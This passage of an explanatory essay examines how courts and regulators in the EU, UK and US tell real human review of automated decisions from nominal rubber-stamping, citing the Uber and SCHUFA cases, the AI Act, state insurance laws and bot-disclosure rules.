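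The two courts differed mainly over what Uber had to prove. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, as a judge in the 1930s might have relied on the Secretary's claim of careful consideration. The appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure made a difference. Uber was in the best position to show what its two employees in Kraków had done and failed to do so, so the court did not need to find out what they had been thinking.

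The classification also affected what Uber had to tell the drivers, because people subject to automated decisions have a right to information about the logic behind them. The court held that Uber could not withhold this information by citing trade secrets. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not fully complied and owed €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

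In August 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the investigation. The Dutch regulator found that no human had intervened in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that the decisions were automated, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Uber said it would appeal, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

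CNIL's list does not include permanent deactivations for fraud, in which Uber had claimed that two employees took part. The fine therefore does not show how regulators would punish a company for nominal review. Proving that nobody reviewed a decision is easier than proving that somebody reviewed it badly, so a company worried about fines still has some reason to put a person in the process.

### When the score is the decision

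The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dealt with nominal reviewers differently in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

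The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the loan applicant might have had no way to obtain an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because a loan officer approves whatever the score suggests.

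But the ruling does not remove the need to find out how people use the score. Suppose one bank rejects nearly everyone with a low score, while another treats the score as one of ten factors and accepts half of its low-scoring applicants. The same score could then count as a decision at the first bank and only as information at the second. SCHUFA would have to know how each bank uses the score to determine its own duties, and a rejected customer would have to know this to claim her rights.

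A presumption could make it easier to tell real human decisions from nominal ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and set up its oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. If courts adopted a similar presumption, an organisation would have to produce evidence that its staff exercise judgment, as the Amsterdam court in effect required of Uber.

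### Making automation easier to admit

Lawmakers can also weaken the incentive to fake human involvement by placing fewer restrictions on decisions that are openly automated. Britain did this in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow solely automated decisions unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

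The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and specify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the present wording, a bank that automates loan decisions may have to argue that it could not reasonably have used people. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the package's changes to the AI Act but left the GDPR changes for later negotiations, so Article 22 remained unchanged.

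Neither reform makes it easier to recognise a real human decision. The proposed Article 22 keeps the word "solely", and Britain's new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The reforms do reduce the incentive to fake human involvement, because a bank that may automate its decisions openly has less reason to pay someone to approve them with a click.

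### Four current tests

A law can require that a person be present, have the power to change the result, know enough to use that power, or actually examine the case. Most current laws combine these requirements.

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how the regulator applies Article 22A. Most of the employers it dealt with thought that their tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO found that in practice many decisions were solely automated. In its example, a manager can see every candidate's score and answers, and has been trained to review all the scores. She reads the answers of candidates whom the software marks green, looks at some of those marked amber, and only glances at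 those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one.

The ICO tests each decision separately, so a successful candidate may receive a human decision while an unsuccessful candidate for the same job does not. The manager's power and training are not enough to make a decision human, and neither is the work of the people who designed the tool. Employers can either have someone properly consider every candidate or admit that some decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards. When the ICO published these findings, its more general guidance on Article 22A was still a draft open for consultation.

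The EU's AI Act gives organisations less incentive to add a token human, because a system that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits counts as high-risk whether or not an official signs the decision letters. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply to systems for hiring, credit and benefits from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus agreement moved the date to 2 December 2027.

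Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly about what overseers are able to do. A developer can comply by building a clear interface with a working override button, even if a customer's staff never press it. A Verfassungsblog article objects that the Act presumes people have almost superhuman abilities to monitor, interpret and intervene. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. Uber also claimed to have two reviewers, but a second reviewer helps only if both really check.

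California's privacy regulator defines human involvement partly by what the reviewer does. Its rules cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules do not cover government agencies, so a Californian benefits claimant could not rely on them.

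Several states have made stricter rules for health insurers, partly in response to cases like Cigna's. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial that involves medical necessity or calls for medical judgment. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, whether software or a nurse. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified health professional to make decisions about medical necessity, and forbids software from denying care on that ground.

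| Law | Main requirement | Evidence that would help to prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Article 22A, as the ICO applies it | Power and conduct in each decision | Records of which answers the manager opened for each rejected candidate, and why she rejected the candidate |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits) | Power and knowledge, mainly through design | Trials in which typical users catch planted errors and override them in time |
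| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | Knowledge, power and conduct | Training records, proof that reversals take effect, and notes on the other information the reviewer used |
| Arizona HB 2175 (from July 2026) | Presence of a doctor, and conduct in each denial | A record of what the doctor read and a reason specific to the patient |

Arizona's law demands the most of a reviewer's conduct, but its requirement of "independent judgment" is also the hardest to verify. Records are much better at showing that a reviewer failed to exercise judgment than that she exercised it. A doctor who denied a claim 1.2 seconds after opening it did not read it, but one who kept it open for ten minutes may have read it carefully or been doing something else. A written reason is better evidence, but software can now draft one for each patient and leave the doctor to sign it, which would put her in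 the same position as the Secretary of Agriculture, whose findings somebody else had prepared.

Results from tests with planted errors are harder to fake, but none of the four laws expressly requires such tests. They would also show only how an insurer's doctors behave in general, so a patient trying to prove that nobody had considered her own claim would still need the record of that claim.

Regulators could make matters worse by relying on override rates instead. If an authority treated a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping, an employer could tell its staff to reverse 2% of the system's decisions. The staff would then look more independent, but they would replace some good decisions with bad ones to meet the quota.

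An insurer can also try to avoid Arizona's test by describing a denial as clerical. It might argue, for example, that rejecting a claim with a missing diagnosis code requires no medical judgment. Sometimes this would be true, but a doctor may have to look at the patient's records to see that the treatment was necessary and that someone forgot the code.

### Telling people about the machine

Other laws correct people's beliefs without changing who decides. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The operator can comply by disclosing the bot. The law would cover a chatbot that poses as a person to sell an airline ticket, but probably not "Sarah", the bot that refuses to refund it. Yet the customer has more need to know that a bot refused her refund than that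 a bot sold her the ticket, because knowing who refused it affects whom she should complain to.

Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose this if the customer clearly asks. The rule is less useful to customers who don't suspect they are talking to a machine, and they are less likely to suspect it when the AI imitates a person convincingly.

Article 50 of the AI Act is broader because it applies even when nothing is being sold and nobody asks. Since August 2026, AI systems that interact directly with people must disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. In the EU, Sarah would have to identify herself as software. But the airline could keep her name and friendly manner, and it would not have to offer the customer a human to talk to.

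The signed benefit letter is harder to fit under Article 50, because a claimant reading a letter is not clearly interacting with an AI system. Article 26 of the Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but this duty has been postponed along with the other high-risk rules. Once it applies, the agency could comply by adding "We used an AI system in assessing your claim" to the letter. The claimant would then know that the agency used AI, but not whether the person who signed the letter decided anything.

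Article 50 also gives publishers an incentive to add a person. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news site with one editor and 500 machine-written articles a day would face the same temptation as the company with 10,000 applications. An editor who spent eight hours a day approving them would have less than a minute for each. Editorial responsibility at least gives readers someone to hold to account, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the facts.

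### Mismatches that the rules miss

Most of these rules address machines that appear to be human, and they do much less about people whose work appears to be automated. Authorities have punished companies that exaggerated their automation to investors, but the laws on bots and AI systems do not require a company to tell a customer that a person is doing the work. Privacy law may require the company to disclose who receives her data, but it might only have to name a category such as "service providers", which would not tell her that a stranger reads her receipts. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to full disclosure. It requires social networks to give reasons when they remove a post and to state whether they used automated means to decide, so a careful reader may be able to infer that a person made the decision.

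The same Act requires human involvement only after a post has been removed. Complaints about removals must go to appropriately qualified staff and cannot be decided by software alone. Verfassungsblog notes that this implies everything before the complaint may be automated. The rule can work well for people who complain, but it does not help someone who doesn't complain because she thinks a moderator has already considered her post.

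Most of the rules do not cover a human with no discretion if no computer is involved. The clerk who had to refuse an insurance card shown on a phone was applying a rule by hand, so Article 22 would not cover her decision. It might apply if the office replaced her with a program that followed the same rule. The driver would be refused either way, but with the program he might have a right to ask for a human, who could be the same clerk with the same instructions. Under the European guidance, her review would count as real human involvement only if she could change the decision.

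The rules also do not address the official who can move urgent claims up the queue but cannot grant them. No law discussed here requires the agency to explain the limits of her role to claimants. A short statement in the letter would be enough, such as "Our staff can correct your details and speed up your claim, but they cannot change the result."

The largest gap is in war. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not cover national security either. In the EU, a job applicant rejected by a manager after a glance may therefore have a right to a real human decision under these laws, while a man approved as a target by an officer after 20 seconds does not. Other laws govern how armies choose targets, but they were not written to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones.
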